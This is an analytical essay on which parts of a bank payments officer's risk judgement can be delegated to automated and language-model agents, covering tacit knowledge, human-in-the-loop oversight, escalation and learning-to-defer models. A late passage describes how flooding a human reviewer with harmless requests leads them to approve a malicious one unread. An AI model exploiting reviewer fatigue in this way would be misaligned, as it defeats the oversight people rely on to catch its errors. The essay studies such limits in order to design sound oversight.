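# Transferring risk-management judgement from human experts to automated agents: what can and cannot be delegated

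## What a risk manager decides, and what it means to delegate it

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud or floods. Banks have departments for it, and hospitals, airlines and software companies face it under other names. Managing this risk takes some planning, but much of the work happens while the operation is running. Someone decides which dangers to watch, where to set limits, when to stop an activity and when to allow a case the rules would block. *Operational judgement* is the skill of making those decisions with incomplete information and limited time.

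Organisations have delegated parts of this work to machines for decades, first using fixed rules (block the card after three wrong PINs) and later statistical models. Large language models that can use software tools now take on longer and less clearly defined tasks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks are quickly building AI into fraud detection and internal controls but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions.

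An *automated agent* is any system that chooses and carries out actions in an operation. It may run on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model, and an agent that runs on a language model is called a *language-model agent*. *Delegation* means giving an automated agent the authority to decide or act within stated limits, while someone else remains accountable.

### One transfer

In an invented case, a payments officer at a mid-sized bank is looking at a transfer of €240,000 from a furniture maker to a supplier's account abroad. It is 4:40 pm on a Friday, and the day's payments close at 5 pm. The furniture maker has been a customer for eleven years, rarely pays a supplier more than €30,000 and has never paid this one.

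The officer first has to notice the odd transfer among several hundred ordinary ones. Large first payments to new foreign accounts are occasionally fraudulent, and the officer estimates the chance at about 4%. Then the officer weighs two possible mistakes. If the bank releases a fraudulent transfer, the money is probably gone by Monday. If it holds an honest one, a supplier goes unpaid over the weekend and a good customer is angry. The officer chooses to hold the transfer, then freezes the payment and phones the customer.

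Two further parts are easier to overlook. The bank requires the customer to confirm any first foreign payment above €100,000 by phone before it is released, but the customer's finance director is on a flight. A colleague remembers that the furniture maker has talked for months about buying a press from this supplier. The officer must decide whether that justifies an exception. The officer also answers for the outcome, whatever it is. If the money vanishes, the officer will have to explain the decision and may lose a bonus or a job.

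A practised officer does all this in a few minutes and would probably call it "looking at the payment". Engineers who design automated systems divide such work into smaller parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from no help at all to a machine that does everything and ignores the human. The seven parts of the officer's work correspond only roughly to these four stages.

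| Part of the work | Stage | How the bank could delegate that part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Gathering and analysing | Software flags large first payments to new accounts, and the officer does everything else |
| Estimating | Analysing | A statistical model prints "4%" beside the transfer |
| Weighing | Somewhere inside deciding | An agent works out what a late payment would cost this customer, and the officer uses the figure |
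| Choosing | Deciding | The officer enters a probability and two costs, and the agent returns "hold" |
| Acting | Acting | The officer decides, and the agent freezes the payment and writes to the customer |
| Making an exception | None | People run the ordinary process, and an agent may waive the phone call when a signed purchase contract is on file |
| Answering for the result | None | The head of payments can take this on, or an outside firm by contract; software has no job or money to lose |

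Splitting the work this way has drawbacks, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues put it. They want designers to judge any split first by how it affects the remaining people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. An officer who sees only flagged transfers may forget what ordinary ones look like, and would then struggle to catch what the software missed.

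### Prediction and judgement

Economists distinguish between two of the parts, estimating and weighing. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) interpret recent AI as an improvement in prediction technology. They reserve the word *judgment* for working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. In their model, a decision-maker considers a risky action whose payoff depends on the state of the world, and working out that payoff takes effort. For the payments officer, the risky action is releasing the transfer, and the unknown state is whether the transfer is fraudulent.

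A little algebra makes the distinction concrete. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank releases a fraudulent transfer, and C the cost of holding an honest one, and suppose for simplicity that the correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing then costs pL on average, and holding costs (1 − p)C. The officer should hold when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

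If L is €240,000 and C is €6,000, to cover an annoyed customer and a late fee, the threshold is about 2.4%. The officer's estimate is 4%, so the officer holds the payment. Now suppose the payment is a deposit on the press, and the customer loses a €20,000 discount if it arrives after the weekend. If the bank counts that discount as the whole cost of a wrongful hold, the threshold rises to about 7.7%, and the same 4% estimate becomes a reason to release the payment.

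A better fraud model reduces the number of cases in which the choice of cost matters. If the model could put the chance of fraud at 0.01%, or at 95%, the officer would make the same decision whichever cost they used. The choice matters only for estimates between the two thresholds, and the odd-looking transfers that reach an officer are presumably the most likely to fall there.

*Judgment* in this sense is much narrower than operational judgement, which also includes noticing, estimating and making exceptions. The division of labour it suggests, in which machines predict and people set the payoffs, is also less accurate than it was in 2018. A language-model agent will readily produce a figure for C when asked, and the figure may be sensible, but that doesn't mean the bank would accept responsibility for it.

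### Whose payoffs?

A bank decides in advance how much fraud it will tolerate, so the officer does not choose C and L by temperament. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines the standard terms for this decision. *Risk capacity* is the most risk an institution can carry without breaching constraints such as capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to customers. *Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take, within that capacity, to achieve its aims. *Risk limits* divide the appetite into measurable amounts for each business line or type of risk.

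Suppose the furniture maker's bank could lose €60 million to fraud in a year before breaching its capital requirements. Its directors are willing to lose €8 million, and the payments department's share of that is €3 million. Under the Board's principles, the directors approve the risk appetite, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into targets and constraints for everyone below them. The €100,000 phone-call rule is set at the last step of this process.

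Some of this work suits a machine very well, because the principles call for limits that are measurable and neither ambiguous nor subjective, which is close to what a programmer needs. Higher-level decisions are harder to delegate. The Financial Stability Board concedes that allocating the total among business lines "entails judgement", and it wants the appetite to cover things that are hard to measure, such as reputation. Exceptions are also difficult. A business line may exceed its limit if, for instance, another one cuts its risk to make room, but this needs approval from senior management and, where appropriate, the board. A single exception for one furniture maker will never reach them, but if an agent made the same exception ten thousand times, it would in effect set a new limit that nobody had approved.

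An organisation can delegate a risk manager's judgement without intending to. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) defines that boundary as the set of decisions about what a system may do, with how much authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to people. It criticises current practice for burying these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. A developer who writes "when in doubt, release" into an agent's instructions has made a choice about how much fraud the bank will tolerate, probably while thinking about customer complaints.

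### Authority and accountability

Suppose the bank now lets an agent hold and release transfers by itself. This is certainly automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system accomplishing by itself a function that a human used to carry out. This definition concerns who does the work. Delegation also concerns who has the right to decide, and writers disagree about what else it involves.

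On the narrow view, only authority moves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to such agents fails, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, include the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well. Part of the gap comes from scope, since their framework covers human delegates too, and a human colleague can accept accountability. For software the wider definition runs into trouble. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences, and it is hard to see what consequences a program bears when the bank can copy, alter or delete it. Financial authorities take the narrow view: even where machines do most of the monitoring, the Financial Stability Board wrote in June 2026, "financial institutions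 and individuals retain ultimate accountability". (The final version of its practices, which are voluntary, came out in October, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported.)

Authority, by contrast, can be delegated almost as broadly or narrowly as the bank wants. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means transferring contractual duties to another party, and works out forms of delegation that an access-control system can check. For the transfer, the bank could use these forms to let the agent release payments only to accounts in the EU, only until the end of the quarter, or only when two of three named officers have agreed. It could also limit how far the agent may pass its authority on to other agents.

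Authority also differs from autonomy, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, points out. A one-line rule that blocks every payment to a sanctioned bank has full authority over those payments but almost no autonomy. A language-model agent can have plenty of autonomy without any authority, as when it spends an hour researching the press manufacturer and then writes the officer a memo.

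### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Once the agent has some authority, the bank must decide what people will still do. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI list three arrangements for human oversight, all of which also appear in the Financial Stability Board's longer list.

With a *human in the loop*, the agent assembles the file on the €240,000 transfer and proposes a hold, but nothing happens until the officer approves. With a *human on the loop*, the agent holds or releases transfers by itself while the officer watches its decisions and can step in. Replacing the agent's decision is an *override*. With a *human in command*, the head of payments sets the agent's goals, limits and degree of independence and looks at the monthly totals, but does not review individual transfers.

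An officer on the loop can reverse a wrongly held payment on Monday morning, but if the agent wrongly releases a payment, the money may be gone before the officer can intervene. A bank might therefore put its officer on the loop for holds and in the loop for releases, so that the agent can hold a payment on its own but needs the officer's approval to release one.

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, argues from theory, without new data, that people can stay out of the loop when decisions are quick, frequent and standardised, the context is well defined and a mistake does little harm. In Ivanov's view, complex decisions with very uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a human in or on the loop, and humans should make any decision that requires high transparency. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) likewise propose matching the form of oversight to the risk.

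These criteria conflict for the furniture maker's transfer. Payment checks are quick, frequent and fairly standardised, which favours leaving people out, but a mistake here would cost €240,000. The Financial Stability Board mentions human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. The bank could let the agent decide payments up to €50,000 and pass larger ones to the officer, which is called *escalation*. If a separate payment system blocks the agent from releasing larger payments, whatever the agent decides, the €50,000 bound is a *hard limit*.

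### Three questions that people run together

The claim that a machine could do the payments officer's job could mean that the officer's judgement can be encoded, that the encoded version would do better than the officer, or that it would be acceptable for the bank to let it decide. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and showing that one is true doesn't settle the other two.

What the bank can encode depends partly on what the officer can explain. The phone-call rule is easy to write down, but the officer's sense that an invoice "looks wrong" may be *tacit knowledge*, which an expert can use but cannot fully put into words. In that case, the bank would have to infer it from past decisions or do without it.

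Whether the encoded version does better depends on which human it is compared with and what each kind of mistake costs. It might beat a tired officer late on a Friday but not the bank's best officer on a quiet morning. Suppose that over a year one system wrongly holds 100 honest transfers and misses 2 frauds, while another wrongly holds 20 and misses 5. The second looks far more accurate, with 25 mistakes against 102. But if a wrongful hold costs €6,000 and a missed fraud costs €240,000, the second system costs the bank €1.32 million and the first costs €1.08 million. Anyone who reports that a machine outperformed the experts has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, how much each kind of mistake matters.

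A bank may allow or refuse delegation whether or not the agent performs better than a person. It may keep decisions on large transfers with its officers even though an agent makes fewer costly mistakes, because the law requires it or because a customer who has lost €240,000 is owed an explanation from a person. The same bank may let an agent handle two million small payments a day, even if the agent is somewhat worse than a careful officer, because it could never hire enough careful officers to review them.

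## Arguments about whether expert judgement can be put into a system

The best-known argument against building expert judgement into a machine starts from the premises that experts know more than they can say and that skilled action does not consist in following rules. If both are true, a system built from the rules that experts state will lack their skill. The argument was aimed at *expert systems*, which programmers built in the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules for a computer. A bank automating its payments officer's work this way would have asked the officer how to recognise a suspicious transfer, then programmed the answer.

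### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how and may even hold a wrong theory about it. In Polanyi's account, a cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the small movements that make it up without attending to them. Focusing on those movements would spoil the ride. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to learn to recognise it at the bedside. An officer who thinks an invoice "looks wrong" may be relying on its spacing or phrasing without having noticed either.

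Polanyi supports this with psychological experiments. In one, researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. They began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when the researchers asked which syllables came before a shock.

So experts probably know more than they can say, but someone else may be able to say it. The researchers knew exactly which syllables came before a shock, and Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. Similarly, an analyst might discover the odd spacing by comparing the invoices the officer rejected with those the officer passed. But Polanyi cautions that a learner who has mastered every part of a skill still has to find out how to coordinate them.

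*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that tacit knowledge cannot be written down because of its structure, so better recording tools would never capture it. But the paper also attributes such capabilities to language models, as its title indicates. If the paper is right, no manual for payments officers could be complete, but a machine might still acquire the skill through training.

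### Whether experts follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, based their criticism of expert systems on how people acquire skills. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes five stages. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver leaving a motorway considers the speed and the road surface, then decides whether to brake. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to work out what to do, while an expert slows down without needing to work it out.

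Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that interviewing experts is a poor way to learn what they do. They say that experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use, so the computer applies a beginner's rules very quickly. When Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, suggested rules to experts, they replied that the rules held only until you had seen enough cases. He complained that knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases", which Dreyfus and Dreyfus think is an accurate description of expertise.

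The Dreyfus brothers' evidence that experts don't use rules is limited. Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that strong play needs little conscious calculation, at least for one player, but the brain could still be applying rules unconsciously. Feigenbaum believed something like this. He compared expertise to tying a shoelace, which people once had to think through and now do automatically. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) concedes that stored rules can't be excluded in principle, but says there is no experimental evidence for them.

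Even if they are right about people, their conclusion about machines applies only to systems that run on experts' stated rules. For those systems, it has some support. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program using rules of thumb he collected from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in a six-game match played by mail.

The sociologist Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that Hubert Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Computers later did so by calculating moves and countermoves, the method Dreyfus thought hopeless, and they needed to look only a little further ahead than before. A machine can therefore beat an expert without working the way the expert does. A bank choosing a fraud system presumably cares more about whether the system outperforms its officers than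 about whether those officers have rules in their heads.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers several different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into types according to what stops people from making it explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells an example Collins found among scientists building an early type of gas laser. Builders working from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was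 essential, but a builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Similarly, a payments officer may know that one supplier always sends crooked scans but never have mentioned it because nobody asked. A machine can acquire this kind of knowledge once someone writes it down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can explain it in principle, even if riders could never use the explanation. It matters for surgeons and pilots but hardly at all for someone approving payments.

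*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals acquire it by living or working in that group. Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a later discovery might change this. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people accept. Much operational judgement looks similar, including how long a good customer will tolerate a delay and when colleagues would consider it sensible to bend the phone-call rule.

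Collins tested how such knowledge works by sending gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard type of detector. The paper looked professional and was by a physics professor, but they chose not to study it. Some of their reasons were easy to state, such as never having heard of the journal, but others concerned style or a sense that this line of attack was outdated. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

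A bank could remove part of that obstacle by giving an agent recordings of the fraud team's meetings and calls, though these would miss remarks made in the corridor. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in an expert community, where it might learn from conversation as Collins did during 45 years among the physicists. They doubt this would be enough, because Collins never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They also warn that expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and that a model learning from uncontrolled talk would lose that protection.

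Predictions about which skills machines will never acquire have often been wrong. Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus and Collins both expected computers never to drive in traffic, Collins because he saw driving as social knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several cities. Collins has objected to Lowney's reading of his work before, so this account may oversimplify his view. His categories of knowledge are probably more useful for finding out where a machine would have to get its knowledge than for predicting what it can never learn.

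### Learning from what experts do

The main reply to Polanyi and Dreyfus is that nobody needs to state the rules. A bank can collect several years of transfers, record what its officers did with each one, and train a model to reproduce their decisions. If the officers were suspicious of invoices with odd spacing, and the invoices are in the data, the model can learn this even though no officer ever mentioned it. For decades, psychologists have fitted much simpler formulas to experts' past judgements, often with good results.

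Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, accepted much of this. They wrote that neural networks turn situations into actions without anyone supplying a theory of the subject, and might produce artificial expertise in isolated domains. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) goes further and argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, where implicit rules that nobody has written out cause the system's behaviour. Davies's sense of the term differs from Polanyi's, but it fits the reply well.

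Research on judges illustrates how far practice can depart from stated rules. According to the 1980 report by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, judges followed the published guidelines in laboratory studies of bail and sentencing, but in their own courtrooms they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. A system trained on courtroom records could have learned this reliance, which a system built from the guidelines would have missed.

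The reply does not help much with cases absent from the record. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that two networks can agree on every case in their training data and give completely different answers to a new one, because the data do not determine what counts as "the same type" of case. They retell a legend about an army network trained to find tanks hidden among trees. All the training pictures with tanks had been taken in sunshine, so the network learned to detect shadows and failed on new photographs.

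A bank could make the same mistake. Suppose that every large first payment its officers released last year went to a supplier in the EU and came with a signed contract. One model might learn to release payments that have a contract, and another to release payments to EU addresses. Both would match the officers' decisions on all of those payments, but they would disagree about a supplier in Brazil with a signed contract. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that human experts avoid such arbitrary differences because they learn the concepts of their field before they gain experience. Modern language models get a rough equivalent from training on a vast amount of text before they are trained on a bank's cases. That should make their predictions about Brazil more sensible, but the text doesn't show what this bank's officers would have done.

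Another problem is that the experts may not be very good. If the officers catch 60% of frauds, a perfect imitation of them also catches 60%. The judges' deference to probation officers may have been wise or lazy, and we couldn't tell which from a model trained to copy it. The Dreyfus account gives a reason to worry about this, because it attributes experts' intuition to experiencing the actual outcomes of tens of thousands of situations. Someone who approves payments but never learns which were fraudulent gets very little of that experience, however much they practise.

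The bank could train its model on confirmed frauds instead of on officers' decisions. This works where outcomes are frequent and quickly known, as with stolen cards, but a disastrous failure may happen only once in a career, which leaves little to learn from. Training on outcomes also changes the project, because the model may perform better than the officers without containing their judgement.

### Whose caution should an agent have?

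Even a perfect copy of the officer's skill would leave open how cautious the agent should be. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) calls this kind of question the *moral proxy problem*, in which it is often unclear on whose behalf an artificial agent is deciding. She distinguishes low-level agents, such as individual users or the people whose decisions a machine takes over, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control thousands of decisions at once. For a payments agent, the furniture maker and the officer are low-level, and the bank's directors and the software company are high-level.

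Thoma argues that the two groups can reasonably want different attitudes to risk. For example, many people would take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average, and few would call them irrational. A common explanation is that the first £100 is worth more to a person than the next £200.

Caution can be reasonable even without that explanation. In another of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, so the second choice is better on average, saving 1.5 lives. Thoma expects that many people would still choose to save one for certain, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She relies on intuition, but the intuition is hard to dismiss, because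 choosing by the average would mean taking the gamble even if the chance of saving three were only 34%, for an average of 1.02 lives against 1.

The designer of a rescue system faces the same choice many times. Thoma calculates that if the choice between the safe option and the 50% gamble comes up a hundred times, with independent outcomes, always gambling has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than always playing safe. Playing safe then seems unreasonable.

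The money gamble shows why repetition matters. Its *standard deviation*, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is £150, three times its £50 average advantage over the safe choice. Over a thousand independent gambles, the advantage grows a thousandfold, to £50,000, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of gambles, to about £4,700, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The total would fall between roughly £141,000 and £159,000 about 95% of the time, compared with £100,000 from making the safe choice every time.

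Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something makes all thousand gambles fail together, and that otherwise each wins with probability 5/9. Each gamble taken alone still has a 50% chance of success (0.9 × 5/9), so a single user would notice no difference, but the difference is large for the designer, who faces a 10% chance that all thousand fail at once.

| Gambles | Average total | Total from playing safe | Chance that gambling does worse |
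|---|---|---|---|
| One | £150 | £100 | 50% |
| A thousand, independent | £150,000 | £100,000 | Less than one in a trillion trillion |
| A thousand, with a 10% chance that all fail together | £150,000 | £100,000 | About 10% |
| A thousand that all win or all lose together | £150,000 | £100,000 | 50% |

If σ is the standard deviation of one gamble, n the number of gambles and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

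σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

In the case with the 10% shock, the correlation ρ between gambles is only about 0.11, but the standard deviation of the total rises from £4,700 to about £50,000, which is as large as the total advantage of gambling. If all the gambles win or lose together, the designer faces the same choice as an individual, but with a thousand times as much at stake.

Thoma explicitly assumes independence, which a bank often can't do. A thousand officers would make somewhat different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one agent share a blind spot, and a gang that finds it can exploit it on a thousand accounts over a weekend. A bank that could absorb €8 million of scattered fraud losses in a year might not survive €60 million in one weekend, so its directors have good reason to make the agent more cautious than the average alone would justify, or at least to cap the total it can release.

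The designer's argument has another weakness, even when outcomes are independent. After a thousand gambles, the group as a whole is £50,000 better off, but about 500 people have nothing when each could have had £100. If the bank pooled the winnings and paid everyone about £150, the cautious customers would have little reason to object. Without pooling, the bank is taking risks with other people's money that they might have refused. The same applies to fraud losses. A bank that reimburses its customers is much more justified in setting the agent's caution by its own average than one that leaves the furniture maker to bear the loss.

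Designers usually build agents to maximise an expected score, and Thoma thinks this tacitly favours the high-level perspective. She suggests that an agent acting for individuals could let them choose their own risk settings or, where their attitudes are unknown, adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Either approach would almost certainly produce worse totals when the risks are independent. Maximising the average also has a drawback, because it gives companies and governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves.

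### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose that at 4:50 pm someone phones the bank, says they are a police detective, and asks it to release the suspicious €240,000 so that investigators can follow the money. The caller may be a detective or a member of the gang. The agent's instructions cover fraud scores, contracts and phone calls to customers, but nobody thought to write a rule for this kind of request.

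Adding a rule about detectives would deal with this case but leave countless others. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that even for ordinary skills, situations differ in more ways than anyone can name, so no set of instructions can be complete. Something will still happen to the money at 5 pm even if the instructions don't mention detectives, so someone must have the right to decide what the instructions leave open. Economists who study contracts call this a *residual control right*.

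The Dreyfus account gives less support than one might expect to the view that this someone must be human because people handle surprises better. Experts get their intuition from familiar cases, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that even an expert calculates like a beginner in an unfamiliar one. The payments officer has probably never dealt with such a request either. A language-model agent could look up the police station's number, suggest calling back and explain why the story is suspicious, without needing a rule about detectives. Its advice might be better than the officer's first reaction.

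A stronger reason for giving the right to a person is that an agent allowed to decide everything its instructions leave open has authority over exactly the cases whose consequences nobody has considered. It could commit the bank to helping a police operation, at the risk of a customer's €240,000, although no director had agreed to take that kind of risk. Someone who can be held accountable for the decision should be able to make or reverse it, and software can't be held accountable in that sense.

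This doesn't require a person to decide every unexpected case. The head of payments could tell the agent to hold the money and call an officer whenever its instructions don't fit, so that the agent acts first and a person keeps the residual right. This works well for this transfer because the bank can release the money on Monday, but it works badly where waiting is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. There, someone would have to authorise the agent in advance to improvise within a set limit on what it may put at risk.

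The instruction also works only if the agent can tell when its instructions don't fit. The network in the tank story had no way to detect that the weather had changed. An agent that treats the detective's call as routine customer contact will not pass it to the officer, even if the bank has clearly reserved the decision for a person.

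## Mathematical models of when to hand over a decision and when to take it back

An instruction to call an officer in doubtful cases doesn't specify how doubtful a case must be. Having an officer check every payment is expensive and delays honest ones, but an officer can't stop a bad payment without checking it. The mathematical models start from a cost comparison simple enough to do by hand.

### When a review pays for itself

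Suppose an agent decides on each transfer and an officer may review the decision before it takes effect. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, d the share of its errors that the officer catches, L the loss that a catch avoids, and c the cost of a review, including the delay. A review then saves p·d·L on average. But officers also overturn some correct decisions. If they do this to a share w of them, at a cost of W each time, review pays when

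p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·w·W.

If an agent is wrong in 4% of cases, each error costs €10,000 and each review costs €50, an officer who caught every error would save an average of €400 per case before the cost of review. Review is therefore worth its cost only if the officer catches more than 50/400, or 12.5%, of the errors. If the officer also overturns 1% of the correct decisions, at €2,000 each, the average cost of a review rises by €19.20 and the required share rises to about 17.3%. Experiments are needed to find out whether real officers catch that many errors.

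The requirement gets much harder to meet as the agent improves. If the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, an officer who catches every error saves €50 per case on average, which is what the review costs, so any wrongful override makes the review a net loss.

Reviewing some transfers may still be worthwhile, because the average error rate may hide large differences between cases. Suppose the 4% comes from a risky tenth of transfers, where the agent is wrong 31% of the time, and an ordinary nine-tenths, where it is wrong 1% of the time. Review is worth its cost on the risky transfers if the officer catches about 2% of errors, but on the ordinary ones only if the officer catches about 70%. If the officer catches half of all errors, reviewing all of 1,000 transfers gains the bank about €131,000, while reviewing only the risky hundred gains about €149,000 for a tenth of the work.

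Engineers have long used this kind of calculation. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how much harm those errors do, and how often failures occur. They also discussed criteria other than the average outcome. A bank would want to use one of these criteria for any loss large enough to threaten its survival.

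### Teaching a system when to ask

To review only the risky cases, the bank needs an agent that can identify them. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that has the option of declining to answer, which engineers call the *reject option*. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains the rule, the system should decline when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of declining. If an error costs €10,000 and passing a case to an officer costs €50, the agent should pass the officer every case in which its chance of error is above 0.5%.

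That is the review rule for an officer who catches every error and never overturns a correct decision. If the officer catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 1%.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that when a system declines to decide a case, a person still has to decide it and may get it wrong. They imagine a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising the unpigmented kind. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer even when its confidence is low. They propose *learning to defer*, in which designers train the system to reduce the errors of the program and the person combined. They prove that this is equivalent to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

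*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, if all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the agent's best answer is. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a payment to a local builder is honest, but the officer knows the builder and gets such cases right 98% of the time. The agent should hand over that payment. It should decide a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange itself, even though it is only 70% sure, because officers get those right just 65% of the time.

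Mozannar and Sontag train a program to decide cases or defer them to an expert by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the program for the correct answer and, if the expert was right about that case, also for asking. Learning to decide and to defer at the same time helps a simple program in particular, because it can leave a group of cases that the expert handles well to the expert and specialise in the others.

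These methods rely on strong assumptions about the expert. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed black box, who may have information the program lacks but whose decisions don't change in response to the program. Mozannar and Sontag need a record of the expert's decisions alongside the correct answers, which a bank can't compile if it never finds out which payments were fraudulent. In both models, the officer is as accurate on the four-hundredth case of the day as on the first. The price of consulting an expert is easier to include. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a known fee and sends the case to the one with the lowest expected total of fee and error.

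Newer models account for expert fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammogram-reading study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system therefore estimates the expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right. It did better than ordinary learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. The system receives the expert's results only on cases it defers, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no direct evidence that she has recovered.

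Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead make the expert's accuracy depend on how much work they have already done, and limit how often the system may consult them. This accounts for an effect that the review rule left out, which is that each question can make the officer worse at answering later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which uses modelling rather than human studies, compares a guard that sends its reviewer five requests with one that sends hundreds. In its model, by the three-hundredth harmless request, the busier reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it.

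An officer may catch a smaller share of errors when reviewing more transfers, and this effect could easily outweigh the benefit of checking more. Suppose the officer catches 80% of errors when reviewing only the hundred risky transfers, but 30% when reviewing all thousand. The officer would then catch about 25 errors with the short list and 12 with the full list.

### When the reviewer is rarely needed

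A well-rested reviewer may also have sensible reasons to stop looking closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a programmer who skims an agent's work as weighing the effort of a closer review against its benefit, so a shallow review is rational if a missed defect seems unlikely to matter.

Economists modelled delegation within organizations long before anyone applied such models to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate who proposed it has the real authority. An officer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's proposals in an afternoon is in the same position as that boss.

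The right to decide also affects how hard people try. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has to work to find out which options are good, and that work is wasted if the boss knows enough to overrule the subordinate. The more often the boss interferes, the less the subordinate tries to learn. Giving the subordinate the final say restores the incentive to learn, but the boss then has to accept some choices that suit the subordinate better than the boss.

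In the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an AI takes the boss's place. Without any effort, the AI has probability E of finding the organisation's best option. A person who makes an effort e has probability e of learning what each option is worth.

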